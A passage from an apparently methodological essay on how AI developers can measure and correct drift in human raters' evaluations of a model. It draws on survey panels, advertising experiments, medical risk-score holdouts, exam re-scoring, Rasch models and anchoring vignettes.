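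This approach gives less conclusive results when more people drop out. For a question about a food-poisoning bacterium, the gap was slightly larger, at 6.17 points, but 18.8% had dropped out. The interview's effect could therefore have been anywhere from 1.10 to 24.27 points, and the lower figure was not distinguishable from zero. To get a single estimate, Das and colleagues had to add an assumption, for instance that the people who stayed differed from the full sample by the same amount at both dates. Under that assumption, the interview accounted for nearly all of the gap on the bacterium question and all of it on the foundation question.

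Significant gaps appeared for three of the four knowledge questions and for none of the questions about behaviour, attitudes or expectations. The first interview had probably prompted some people to look things up. These results offer only limited reassurance about raters, because their scores depend partly on what they know, such as where the model tends to fail.

The size of a gap does not show which group's answers are better. Das and colleagues point out that people who answer repeatedly may learn to interpret the questions correctly, which makes their answers more accurate, but may also learn that saying "no" avoids follow-up questions, which makes their answers less accurate. If people report less unemployment at later interviews, either kind of learning could be the reason. The agency would need evidence from outside the survey, such as payroll records, to find out which. In the pension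 foundation case, both groups may have answered truthfully. The experienced respondents really were more likely to have heard of the foundation, but they no longer represented the population.

Okubo shows that if people can drop out for any reason, one refreshment sample usually gives only a range of possible effects. Further interviews with the same people do not narrow that range unless researchers assume a link between dropout at different dates. For normally distributed answers, the range for the average effect on the stayers is 0.70 standard deviations wide when 80% of people stay, and 1.29 when 60% stay.

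If raters' severity has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as in the earlier example, those ranges are 0.35 and 0.65 points wide. If veterans rate the same outputs 0.35 points higher than newcomers, the exposure effect could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.53 points when a fifth of the veterans' original intake has quit, and from 0.03 to 0.67 points when two-fifths have quit. Sampling error would widen both ranges.

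A developer can do better by having every recruit rate a batch of outputs before they start working with the model. If those who stayed were 0.15 points more lenient on that batch than their whole intake, and the developer assumes this difference has persisted, the remaining 0.20 of the 0.35 points is the exposure effect. The assumption could fail, for example if people quit because they had come to dislike the model, which their first ratings would not show.

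The recruitment schedule also limits what a developer can learn. Okubo proves that a developer cannot measure ordinary curvature in the effect (whether it levels off or speeds up from one round to the next) if the panel adds people at a fixed interval longer than one round. If recruits arrive only every second round, the raters present at any time differ in experience by an even number of rounds, so the developer never sees people with one completed round alongside people with none. Adding an intake after an odd number of rounds, and following it for long enough, can fill this gap.

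### What users learn from advertisements

Google encountered the problem in its search advertising. People who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them, a habit that its researchers call ads blindness. An experiment that shows extra advertisements to half of users measures this habit together with the immediate effect of the extra advertisements on clicks. The immediate effect is usually much larger, and small seasonal changes in it can hide the habit completely.

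*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated the effect of the page users are seeing from the effect of earlier exposure to ads. For about three months, one group sees the usual page and another sees it with extra advertisements. Then both groups see the same page. Any difference in their clicking during this final period, the post-period, must come from what they saw before. Google also compares the groups during a similar period at the start to check that they were alike.

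A post-period gives no results until the experiment is over, so Google added a third group. It drew this group afresh each day from a large pool of users (strictly, browser cookies, which only roughly correspond to people) who otherwise saw the usual page. For one day, the users it drew saw the page with extra advertisements. The long-term group saw the same page on the same day, so again the groups differed only in their past exposure.

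*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) shows that this design relies on the same subtraction as the comparison of experienced and unexposed raters. Seasonal changes and the page's immediate effect are the same for both groups, so they cancel and leave only the effect of learning.

Google tracked users' willingness to click on advertisements after each of ten changes to the advertisements' number and ranking. Each time, this willingness moved gradually towards a new level, and exponential curves with a common learning rate fitted all ten changes reasonably well. This gives some support to the formula for rotating raters in the previous section, which assumes a build-up of the same shape. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes the learning to the quality of the advertisements that people had seen or clicked. Based on these findings, Google cut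 the number of advertisements in mobile search by about half over two years, which benefited both users and the business.

Users clicked less because earlier advertisements had wasted their time, so Google treated the learned effect as evidence about quality rather than an error to remove. The same applies when raters mark a model down because they have learnt where it fails. Their E is negative, and subtracting it would overstate the model's quality.

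LinkedIn used the same design to study advertisements in its news feed. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes long-term groups of about a million members each and a pool of about 50 million, whose members had a 0.42% chance of seeing the altered feed. The learned effects were much smaller than the immediate ones, but most were still developing after three months. Daily visitors settled into new habits faster than occasional visitors. A developer should therefore record how many sessions each rater has had with the model, since raters who joined on the same day may differ greatly in exposure.

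Sadeghi and colleagues propose a method for Microsoft that needs only the usual two groups. It compares the gap between treatment and control at the start of an experiment with the gap later. If the treatment group makes 5 more clicks per 100 users than the control group in the first week and 3 more in the fourth, the estimated learned effect is −2. The method assumes that the immediate effect stays constant. If the tested change has a larger immediate effect in December than in November, the estimated learned effect will include that difference.

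One of their examples shows that first reactions can also mislead. An experiment on Microsoft's news page replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app, and clicks on the button rose by 28%. The increase shrank quickly over the following days, probably because people who expected the website kept clicking until they understood the change. An unexposed rater's score is also a first reaction, so it may reflect appeal or confusion that would fade as the rater got used to a new style of answer.

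To copy Google's daily groups, a developer would need a reserve of people who normally rate other material. Suppose that 200 raters, assigned at random, work with the model every day, and 600 others form the reserve. Each week the developer draws 30 people from the reserve to rate the same outputs as the 200. Each reservist rates the model's outputs only about once every 20 weeks, so their exposure stays low. With the same standard deviation of 0.5 for severity, one week's comparison has a 95% margin of error of at least 0.19 points. Over 13 weeks, 390 different reservists could take part, which would reduce the margin for the average gap to about 0.09 points.

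### Risk scores that change the patients

A medical risk score estimates a patient's chance of a bad outcome from facts such as age and blood pressure. Doctors treat the patients with high scores, so fewer of those patients come to harm. If statisticians later refit the score on the same patients' records, the old warning signs will precede few bad outcomes, and the new score will underestimate the danger. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, compare this to influenza vaccination. A high risk of influenza leads to widespread vaccination, and a naive analyst who sees the low number of cases that follows could conclude that nobody needs the vaccine.

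Take a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated, and suppose that the probability of treatment equals the assessed risk, ρ. The outcome then occurs with probability

0.1ρ + 0.5(1 − ρ) = 0.5 − 0.4ρ

A score fitted before anyone used it would be 50%. Doctors would then treat half of these patients, and the refitted score would be 30%. Later refits would give 38%, 34.8% and 36.1%, converging to the solution of ρ = 0.5 − 0.4ρ, which is 0.5/1.4, or about 36%. This score is performatively stable, since refitting returns the same number, and it correctly predicts outcomes while doctors use it. But it understates the untreated risk by 14 percentage points. This harms patients, because doctors who see 36% treat fewer of them than doctors who see 50%. About 36% of patients suffer the outcome with the stable score, compared with 30% if doctors knew the untreated risk.

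Liley and colleagues prove that repeated refitting can also fail to settle. Suppose doctors react more strongly, treating with a probability of 2.5 times the score, up to 100%. An initial score of 50% leads them to treat everyone, so the refitted score is 10%. At that score they treat a quarter of patients, and the next refit gives 40%. At 40% they treat everyone again, so the score keeps alternating between 10% and 40%.

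As a remedy, Liley and colleagues suggested keeping a holdout set, and Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023) worked out the details in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. The hospital selects some patients at random and computes no score for them. Their doctors follow normal good practice, and statisticians fit the next score to these patients' outcomes alone. The new score therefore estimates the risk under normal practice without a score, which equals the untreated risk only if patients without a score go untreated.

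Using patients who were scored but not treated would not work, because the score helped determine who went untreated. Correcting for treatment statistically is also difficult, since records are often incomplete and rarely show how much a score influenced a doctor's decision.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that withholding a useful score from some patients seems ethically doubtful, but they argue that the alternative is often worse, because without a holdout set the updated score becomes inaccurate for everyone. This argument does not apply where it would be unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score.

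### How large a holdout should be

A larger holdout set makes the next score more accurate, but leaves more patients without one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the total cost of holding out n patients from a population of N as

cost(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model fitted to n people. As n grows, k₂(n) falls, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the model's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the best n grows with the square root of N, so a population four times as large needs a holdout set only twice as large.

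The hospital can also choose how often to update the score. Suppose it refits the score a number of times per year proportional to N^(1/3), and each time holds out a number of patients proportional to N^(1/3). The number of patients who go without a score each year is then proportional to N^(1/3) × N^(1/3) = N^(2/3). Errors from fitting the model to limited data cause a loss proportional to 1/N^(1/3) per patient, or N^(2/3) over all patients. The score also goes out of date between updates, which causes a loss per patient proportional to the time between updates. That time is proportional to 1/N^(1/3), so the total loss is again proportional to N^(2/3).

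The total excess cost, compared with using a perfect score, therefore grows as N^(2/3), so a population a thousand times as large has 100 times the excess cost. Under the same assumptions, the excess cost grows at least in proportion to N if the score is never updated, is refitted naively, or is updated by any method that leaves a lasting bias.

The proof assumes that risks drift gradually, that the loss from a score is proportional to its squared error, and that this error can shrink towards zero with more data. If the model has the wrong form, some error always remains, and the loss with a holdout set also grows in proportion to N, though it should still be lower than with the other methods.

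Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply their method to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. For a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score refitted every five years, N is about 400,000. They estimate the best holdout size at 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), about 2.6% of the total, and expect 8,172 cases over the five years. A second method, which assumes less about the shape of k₂, gives a holdout of 13,313 women and 8,164 expected cases. The expected case counts barely differ, so the exact size matters little near the optimum. Making the holdout too small is worse than making it too large, because accuracy falls quickly when the sample is small.

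These figures are best read as an illustration, because they come from synthetic data designed to resemble the original patients. The paper's text also gives the reduction in risk from aspirin as 37%, while its cost formula implies 63%.

### From patients to raters

A holdout set works only if the score does not affect the care of the patients in it. Doctors who have used a score for a long time may learn how it behaves and apply its logic to patients without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having separate doctors for each group. A developer could likewise assign people, rather than outputs, to the exposed and unexposed groups, and never move anyone from the exposed group to the unexposed one, because hiding the model's name and suggestions from experienced evaluators does not undo their earlier exposure.

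Unlike hospitals, developers can log every session a rater has with the model and every suggestion the rater sees. They can check whether the gap between groups increases with recorded exposure, as it should if the model is the cause. Google's researchers used this kind of check to confirm that the effects they had measured were real.

The calculation of size carries over with different costs. An unexposed rater costs money to recruit, say c, and misjudging the exposure effect by x points does damage of vx². If severity varies between raters with a standard deviation of σ, and the exposed group is large enough to ignore its error, the expected total is cn + vσ²/n. This is lowest when

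n = σ√(v/c)

If an error of 0.1 points does damage equal to the cost of 40 raters, v/c is 4,000. With σ at 0.5, the best group size is then about 32 raters. If the same error did four times as much damage, the best size would double.

The medical holdout group differs from a group of unexposed raters because it provides observed outcomes. A woman in the holdout set either develops pre-eclampsia or does not, whatever her doctor believes about her risk, so a well-specified score fitted to enough such women approaches the true risk under normal practice. A rating has no separate outcome to check it against, because the rater's judgment is itself the measurement. As a developer recruits more unexposed raters, their average therefore approaches Q + S + B rather than Q.

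## Re-rating a fixed reference set

Comparing experienced raters with unexposed ones cannot measure a change in the shared standard, S. Re-rating a reference set can reveal such a change. Because Q and B stay the same for the stored outputs, any change in their mean rating is

R(stored outputs, now) − R(stored outputs, then) = ΔS + ΔE

If the stored outputs averaged 4.80 last year and average 5.10 now, the raters have become 0.30 points more generous. If the new version scores 0.60 higher than its predecessor did last year, subtracting 0.30 leaves 0.30 for ΔQ + ΔB. The method does not show how much of the raters' added generosity comes from working with the model and how much from a general change in standards.

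### Trend scoring

Testing organisations call this method trend scoring. When a later administration of a test reuses a question that needs a written answer, they mix some of the earlier answers, unlabelled, with the new ones and have the current raters score them all.

*Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items* (Liao, Wang and Cao, 2019) describes how the Educational Testing Service (ETS) in the United States re-rated old answers to a licensing exam for educators. The exam has 80 multiple-choice questions and seven written ones. For each of two forms of the exam, ETS drew more than 500 earlier candidates at random and had current raters score their written answers again. These candidates' average total score fell by 0.84 points out of a possible 114 on form A and rose by 0.72 points out of 113 on form B.

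New candidates on form B averaged 82.9, 1.7 points higher than the earlier candidates' original average of 81.2. More lenient scoring accounts for 0.72 points of this difference, so the real improvement was about one point.

Mixing old and new answers stops raters from treating the old ones differently. It also ensures that the same people score both, so if the current pool includes many harsh raters, they lower both averages and the effect cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other. If one team re-rates the stored outputs and another rates the new version, the developer will mistake a difference between the teams for a difference in quality.

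Trend scoring needs no correct labels. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) contrasts it with seeding a batch with answers that experts have already scored, which lets supervisors find inaccurate raters and retrain or dismiss them. A trend adjustment only makes two groups of raters comparable. If last year's raters overlooked many factual errors and this year's catch them, the adjustment will convert this year's scores to last year's laxer standard.

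### First scores against second scores

An analyst begins with a table of first scores against second scores. In this illustration, the organisation has selected 200 old answers, 100 that originally passed and 100 that failed.

| First score | Passed on re-scoring | Failed on re-scoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Fail | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Exact agreement, the share of answers with the same score both times, is (90 + 60)/200, or 75%. A paired t-test uses the change in each answer's score, which is +1 for 40 answers, −1 for 10 and zero for the rest. The average change is 0.15 with a standard error of about 0.034, so t is 4.4, well beyond the value of about 2 needed for significance at the 5% level. Stuart's Q tests whether the two sets of scores have the same distribution. With only two categories it equals (40 − 10)²/(40 + 10) = 18, well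 above the 5% threshold of 3.84. With more categories, it can also detect changes that don't affect the average, such as raters starting to avoid the extremes of the scale.

The raters in this case have not changed, but both tests indicate that they have become more lenient. The table applies the scoring behaviour from an example in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) to a balanced selection. The first rater passes 80% of all answers. A second rater, working in the same period, passes 90% of the answers that the first rater passed and 40% of those that the first rater failed, so the second rater also passes 80% overall (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%). Many of the relatively few failed answers were borderline or unlucky, and a selection that is half fails contains too many of them.

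The usual tests assume that the whole table is one random sample of answers (multinomial sampling). Selecting answers by their first score fixes the row totals in advance, so each row is a separate sample. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, calculated that such selection can seriously distort exact agreement and the t-statistic.

McClellan and colleagues' tables show how the result depends on the selection. A random selection, with 80% passes, gives exact agreement of 84%. If the organisation selects 90% passes, agreement rises to 87% and the pass rate drops to 85% on re-scoring, as if raters had become stricter. If it selects 70% passes, agreement falls to 81% and the pass rate rises to 75%, as if they had become more lenient. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, also varies with the selection, at 0.50, 0.41 and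 0.525 in the three cases. The odds ratio is the same in all three, but it measures how closely the two scores are related, not whether raters have become more lenient.

A poor selection can also hide real drift. McClellan and colleagues note that the 2022 study found selections with effectively no chance of revealing a change in scoring. In the table above, unchanged raters pass 130 of the 200 answers on re-scoring. Raters who had become strict enough to pass only 100 would appear unchanged.

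### Regression to the mean

These distortions are a form of regression to the mean. A score depends partly on the quality of the answer and partly on luck, such as getting a generous rater. Answers with high first scores tend to have been lucky, and their luck will probably not repeat. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers. If reliability is 0.6 and scores are roughly normally distributed, then

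expected second score = average + 0.6 × (first score − average)

Papers chosen because they scored 2 points above average will therefore average only 1.2 points above it when re-rated. The 0.8-point drop looks like stricter rating even if the raters have not changed. Similarly, raters will seem to have become stricter if a developer builds the reference set from a model's highest-rated outputs, and more lenient if the developer uses its worst failures.

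The simplest remedy is to select outputs at random or in proportion to how common each score was. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) tested several methods in simulations covering 78,750 combinations of conditions. The paired t-test falsely detected drift far too often when the selection had equal numbers of each score, but not when the selection was proportional.

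Proportional selection leaves few examples of rare scores, which supervisors may need to diagnose raters' mistakes. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large American testing programme, therefore selects some answers proportionally and others in equal numbers. In the simulations, such mixtures generally still gave too many false alarms.

If the selection was not proportional, the analyst can reweight the table. In the example, passes made up 80% of the original answers but 50% of the selection, so each pass gets a weight of 1.6 and each fail a weight of 0.4. The 10 answers that went from pass to fail then count as 16, and the 40 that went from fail to pass also count as 16, so the apparent leniency disappears. But Donoghue and colleagues warn that reweighting corrects only the expected value of each statistic, and the usual significance tests may still be wrong.

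Donoghue and Sgammato recommend a conditional analysis, which requires a second score from the original period. For all answers with a given first score, the analyst compares the second score from that period with the score now. In the example, 40% of failed answers passed a second scoring in the original period. If 40% pass now, there is no sign of drift, but 55% would suggest that raters have become more lenient towards weak answers. The analyst repeats the comparison for each first score and combines the differences, giving more weight to scores that were more common. In the simulations, this method gave false alarms about 2% of the time under every kind of selection, and detected 79% of real changes on average.

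A developer using this method should have two people independently rate every output when it enters the reference set. In the example with a reliability of 0.6, the second ratings would average 1.2 points above the mean. If new ratings a year later average 1.5 points above the original mean, raters have become 0.3 points more lenient. Comparing the new ratings with the first ones, which were 2 points above the mean, would suggest that raters had become 0.5 points stricter.

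### How much drift testing programmes find

The largest study among these sources found very little drift. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (Measurement Incorporated, 2019) describes how researchers at that scoring company used expert-scored answers as benchmarks to measure drift in a multi-state American testing programme from 2016 to 2018. Raters' strictness was fairly stable in mathematics and increased slightly for short answers in English. For essays, raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The estimated effect on students' final scores was less than one point, on scales spanning 432 to 582 points.

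This is encouraging, but shifts in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out in the total. The raters also worked for a company that monitors scoring with benchmark answers. People who rate a chatbot's helpfulness apply a vaguer standard, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that voters on Chatbot Arena did become stricter.

Even modest drift can cause large errors in the licensing exam's scores if nobody corrects for it. ETS has to equate the scores, which means converting those from one administration to their equivalents on another. Liao and colleagues consider an error of more than half a point large because it tends to change the score the candidate receives. When they included written answers in the link between administrations but did not re-score the old ones, the typical error was 0.91 points on form A and 0.75 on form B. When one current rater re-scored each old answer, the error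 fell to between 0.27 and 0.41, relative to a benchmark that used two raters.

They also tried linking the administrations through the multiple-choice questions alone, which avoids human scoring. The errors were between 0.73 and 0.93 points, though smaller for candidates in the middle of the range. This method assumes that two groups differ as much in written work as in multiple-choice work, but on this exam the two skills correlated at only about 0.70, even after correcting for measurement error. A developer who uses automatically checked tasks to correct ratings of open-ended answers makes a similar assumption.

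The errors affected few pass-fail decisions. At the three pass marks Liao and colleagues examined, every method agreed with the benchmark for at least 97% of candidates. But they point out that a series of small shifts in the same direction could substantially change the standard for passing.

The drift also varied with answer quality. On form A, current raters were stricter towards average answers, while on form B they were more lenient towards weak ones. A single average correction would have been too small for some candidates and too large for others. A developer should therefore check separately how much ratings have changed for weak, average and strong stored outputs.

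### Models of rater severity

Simple subtraction works best when everyone rates a similar mix of outputs. If raters see different outputs or join at different times, a many-facet Rasch model can estimate each rater's severity. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) uses a version that lets severity change. If a rater is equally likely to give either of two neighbouring scores and then becomes 0.4 less severe on the log-odds scale, the probability of the higher score rises to about 60%.

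Earlier models estimated a rater's severity in each period separately. Uto's model assumes that severity in one period is close to severity in the previous one, and estimates how much each rater's severity tends to vary. This helps most when data are scarce. In simulations with two raters per essay, the typical error in estimated severity was 0.277, compared with 0.401 for a model that treated the periods as unrelated, on a scale where essay quality has a standard deviation of 1.

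Such a model cannot replace a reference set. Uto also collected real data from ten raters who scored the same 134 essays over four days in random order, so the essays scored each day were about equally good. A developer's later outputs, however, come from newer versions of the system being rated and may well be better. If raters score each output in only one period, only the statistical model's prior assumptions can separate a 0.4 improvement in all the outputs from a 0.4 drop in all the raters' severity. Stored outputs provide the missing information if raters score them in both periods and the statistical model assigns each a single, fixed quality.

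*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) models other ways raters can change during a sequence of ratings. In its model, a rating can depend on the quality of whatever the rater judged immediately before. How sharply raters separate good from bad can also change gradually, for instance as they learn or get tired. The paper applies the model to ratings of smells and of healthcare professionals' performance.

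Both effects could mislead a developer who relies on a reference set. A stored output that used to appear after mediocre ones may now appear after much better ones and look worse by comparison. If its rating falls by 0.20 for this reason, the developer will conclude that raters have become stricter and overrate the new version by 0.20 points. Recording the order of the ratings lets the developer estimate and remove this effect. Tired raters may score good outputs lower and bad outputs higher without changing the average. The developer can detect this by checking whether the gap between the ratings of the best and worst stored outputs has narrowed.

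### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers use a similar method for questions that people interpret differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes the economist Amartya Sen on self-reported illness in India. Kerala has the country's highest life expectancy, but its people report by far the most illness. People in Bihar, where life expectancy is low and medical facilities are poor, report very little. Taken literally, these answers would mean that people in Bihar are healthier than people in Kerala.

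King and colleagues propose asking people to rate both themselves and several hypothetical people, described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. In a survey about political influence, for example, one vignette describes a woman without clean drinking water whose neighbours are about to vote in a candidate who has promised to help. Another describes a man with the same problem who cannot vote and suffers in silence. Respondents rate themselves and each person described on the same scale, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The researcher then compares each respondent's self-rating with their ratings of the vignettes.

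The same approach works for a rater whose standard changes. Suppose someone rates three stored outputs 2, 4 and 6, and a new output 5. A year later, they rate the stored outputs 3, 5 and 7, and the latest version's output 6. The raw rating for new output has risen by a point, but each new output falls between the second and third stored ones, so there is no sign of improvement.

This reasoning depends on two assumptions. The first is response consistency, meaning that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. It fails if respondents who feel inferior to the people in the vignettes apply a stricter standard before saying that they themselves have "a lot of say". For a developer, it fails if raters use the scale differently for stored outputs than for new ones, for instance because exposure has made them more generous only towards the latest version's style.

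The second assumption is vignette equivalence, which means that everyone perceives the same level of the quality being measured in each vignette, apart from random error. King and colleagues give an example in which some respondents think a vignette is about elections and others think it is about personal connections. Similarly, if a stored answer contains a subtle bug that experienced raters notice and newcomers miss, the two groups are in effect rating different answers. The developer may then mistake the experienced raters' greater skill for greater severity.

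These assumptions often fail. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested them with older people in eight countries in Africa and Asia and found that neither held between countries, though vignette equivalence held within some. *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question* argues that equivalence matters less when researchers compare a person's ratings only with that person's earlier ones. A developer can benefit by having at least some of the same people rate the stored outputs both times, though those people will have gained exposure to the model in between.

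*Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* combines a paired t-test on identical vignettes with a measure of how well each person's two ratings agree. It uses both because the average can stay the same while individual ratings change a lot. In that case, the vignettes are too unreliable to show whether the standard is stable.

### Recognition and leakage

Raters may remember a stored output and repeat their old rating. They may also realise that it is part of a check and rate it more carefully than usual. In either case the set will show less drift than is occurring. To counter this, the developer can store enough outputs that nobody rates the same one twice for a long time. With 300 outputs and 15 per rater in each round, a person can take part in 20 rounds without a repeat. If the developer wants someone to rate the same output twice, a long interval between the ratings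 helps.

Raters can also tell that an output is stored, even if they have never seen it before, from its old-fashioned style or a reference to last year's news. The developer can leave out outputs that reveal their age, and mix other old outputs into the batch so that raters can't identify the reference set by its style.

A reference set can leak when its stored outputs and their scores end up in training materials. If supervisors use them as examples when training raters, the raters will learn the official score for each one. Their ratings of the reference set will then stay constant even if their ratings of everything else drift. The same can happen with an automated judge or reward model whose training data include the set. If the set instead leaks into the rated model's training data, newer versions may start to imitate the stored outputs, and people who work with those versions may come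 to like the outputs more.

To prevent the reference set from leaking or becoming familiar to raters, the developer can keep it out of training data and rater instructions, restrict access to it, and search new training data for passages from it. The developer can also hold back a reserve of outputs that raters scored at the start and nobody has used since. If ratings of the reserve have risen by 0.30 while ratings of the regular set have not moved, the regular set has probably leaked or become familiar.

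### Overfitting to the reference set

Even a set that never leaks can lose its value if the developer keeps using it to make decisions. A developer might use 400 correctly labeled outputs to choose among 100 reward models, each of which would agree with the correct labels 80% of the time over the long run. On 400 outputs, the standard error is two percentage points, so if the models' errors are independent, the best model will score about 85% by luck. The developer will then expect 85% from a model that achieves 80%. The same thing happens when a developer tries many sets of rater instructions and keeps the one that makes drift on the stored outputs look smallest.

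Standard corrections for multiple comparisons can deal with this if the developer fixes the 100 candidates in advance, but not if each new candidate depends on earlier results, which is how people usually develop models. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose a reusable holdout for this situation. The developer works freely with one set of data but can access a second, hidden set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout.

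The algorithm compares each candidate's performance on the two sets. If the results are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns a figure with random noise added. The developer therefore learns very little about the hidden set and has little to overfit to. The number of questions the algorithm can answer reliably grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) counts this restriction on overfitting as a limitation of the method.

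Dwork and colleagues also analyse a simpler option: giving the developer only short answers, such as whether agreement on the hidden set is at least 80%. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences. If a test chosen in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a misleading result, a test chosen after seeing ten such answers has a chance of at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%.

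Thresholdout's guarantee assumes that the items in the hidden set are drawn independently from the population of interest, so it does not cover a set of near-identical prompts or one that no longer resembles what people ask the model to do. No method of this kind can correct labels that were wrong to begin with.

### When the stored outputs are out of date

After several releases, every current output may be better than anything in the reference set. Raters then give all the stored outputs low scores, so re-rating them measures only how strictly raters judge poor work. Their strictness towards good work can differ, as the licensing exam showed. If raters have become 0.10 points more generous to outputs that score around 3 and 0.40 points more generous to those around 6, re-rating a set whose outputs all score about 3 will miss most of the drift affecting the new version.

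The developer should therefore choose outputs that cover the whole scale, including some that are better than the current model usually produces. Experts can write these or improve existing outputs. As models get better, the developer will have to add stronger examples.

A stored answer can also become outdated. Code may call a function that the latest version of a library has removed, or medical advice may follow guidelines that doctors have since revised. Raters are right to mark these answers down, but the lower ratings will make it look as if the raters have become stricter. Stating a date in the prompt and asking raters to judge the answer as of that date solves part of the problem. The developer should remove answers that nobody can judge fairly anymore.

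### Labels that already reflect a model

The "correct" labels in a reference set may contain an exposure effect. Suppose experienced raters supplied the labels, and working with the model had made those raters 0.30 points too generous. Unexposed raters who judge the same outputs accurately will then seem 0.30 points too strict, and a supervisor may retrain them to match the error. Trend scoring is less vulnerable because an exposure effect that is the same in both periods cancels out when the developer calculates the change.

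A similar problem can arise in machine translation, where developers often score a system by how closely its wording matches a human translation. To save time, a translator may produce this reference by correcting an existing system's output, which is called post-editing. Two equally good systems might each match 10 of the 20 words in an independent translation. If the translator instead starts from the first system's output and keeps 16 of its words, the first system will match 80% of the reference, while the second will still match about 50%.

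Labels that come directly from a language model can also vary with small choices, such as the wording of the prompt or the choice of model. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found that such choices could shift annotation results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They also stress that high average accuracy does not rule out serious bias. For example, a model might label 1,000 outputs, half from each of two versions, with 95% accuracy. If all 50 errors mark the newer version's failures as passes, that version's pass rate will be 10 percentage points too high.

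The developer should get labels from unexposed people who work without seeing any model's suggestions, or from outcome audits where possible. Translators should likewise start from the source text rather than a model's draft. The developer should record who produced each label, what they had seen, and the exact model and prompt if a model was involved. If the set already exists, independently relabelling a random sample will show whether the old labels favour a particular model.

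### Replacing the set without losing the trend

Every reference set eventually leaks or ages, so a developer will need to replace it. They can keep the record of drift by having raters score the old and new sets together in at least one round. For example, raters might score set A in rounds 1 and 2, and set B in rounds 2 and 3. If the average for A rises from 4.80 to 5.00 and the average for B rises from 5.40 to 5.50, ratings have drifted upwards by 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 between rounds 1 and 3. Set B can contain much better outputs than set A, because only the change within each set matters.

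Each link in such a chain adds some error. If the errors are independent and each link has the same standard error, their variances add up, so

standard error of the total = standard error of one link × √(number of links)

If each link has a standard error of 0.05, the total has a standard error of 0.10 after four links and 0.15 after nine. The error can grow more slowly if the same people rate both sets in the shared round. If these raters happen to be harsh in round 2, the second score of A and the first score of B fall by similar amounts, which cancel in the sum.

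Errors in the same direction accumulate much faster than random ones. Suppose a developer builds each new set from the latest version's highest-rated outputs and compares later scores with those same ratings. Regression to the mean will lower the later scores, which makes evaluators look stricter than they are at every link. If this bias is 0.05 points per link, it adds up to 0.45 after nine links, three times the standard error from chance. Selecting outputs at random for each new set avoids this bias.

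The developer can also keep a small core of outputs in every round, which links the first round directly to the latest. A core a quarter the size of the full set has about twice the standard error, or 0.10 in this example, which is still less than the 0.15 for nine links. The core has had the most time to leak and go out of date, so the developer should compare its estimate with the chain's. If the core shows no drift and the chain shows 0.40, the most likely explanations are that raters have become familiar with the core or that the links share a bias. Re-rating the sealed reserve can help distinguish between them.

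## Randomizing which overseers see the model's suggestions

Developers can give overseers an AI assistant that proposes a score, points out faults or gathers evidence about the output under review. If the assistant is the model being rated, or a close relative of it, seeing its suggestions is a form of exposure that adds to E at the moment of rating. Re-rating a reference set cannot isolate this part of E, because a change in the stored outputs' mean score combines E with S. A developer can measure it by randomly choosing which overseers see the suggestions.

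### Why volunteers mislead

Suppose the assistant is optional. Overseers who open it give an average rating of 5.60, and those who don't give 5.20. The gap of 0.40 may overstate the effect of the suggestions, because people who choose to consult an AI probably thought better of it to begin with. If they were already 0.30 points more generous before the assistant existed, the suggestions added only 0.10. The gap can also understate the effect. If overseers open the assistant mainly for outputs that confuse them, and confusing outputs tend to be poor, the assisted ratings will be low whatever the assistant suggests.

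Attitudes to AI affect how people treat its suggestions. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had answered a survey about AI at least a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably overlooked more of its errors than those who were sceptical. A developer could adjust for attitudes, but only for those that had been measured. Randomly assigning which overseers see the suggestions makes the two groups alike on average in every respect, measured or not.

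If both groups rate the same outputs in the same period, Q, S and B cancel, and so does the effect of the overseers' earlier work with the model:

R(suggestions shown) − R(suggestions hidden) = the part of E that the suggestions cause

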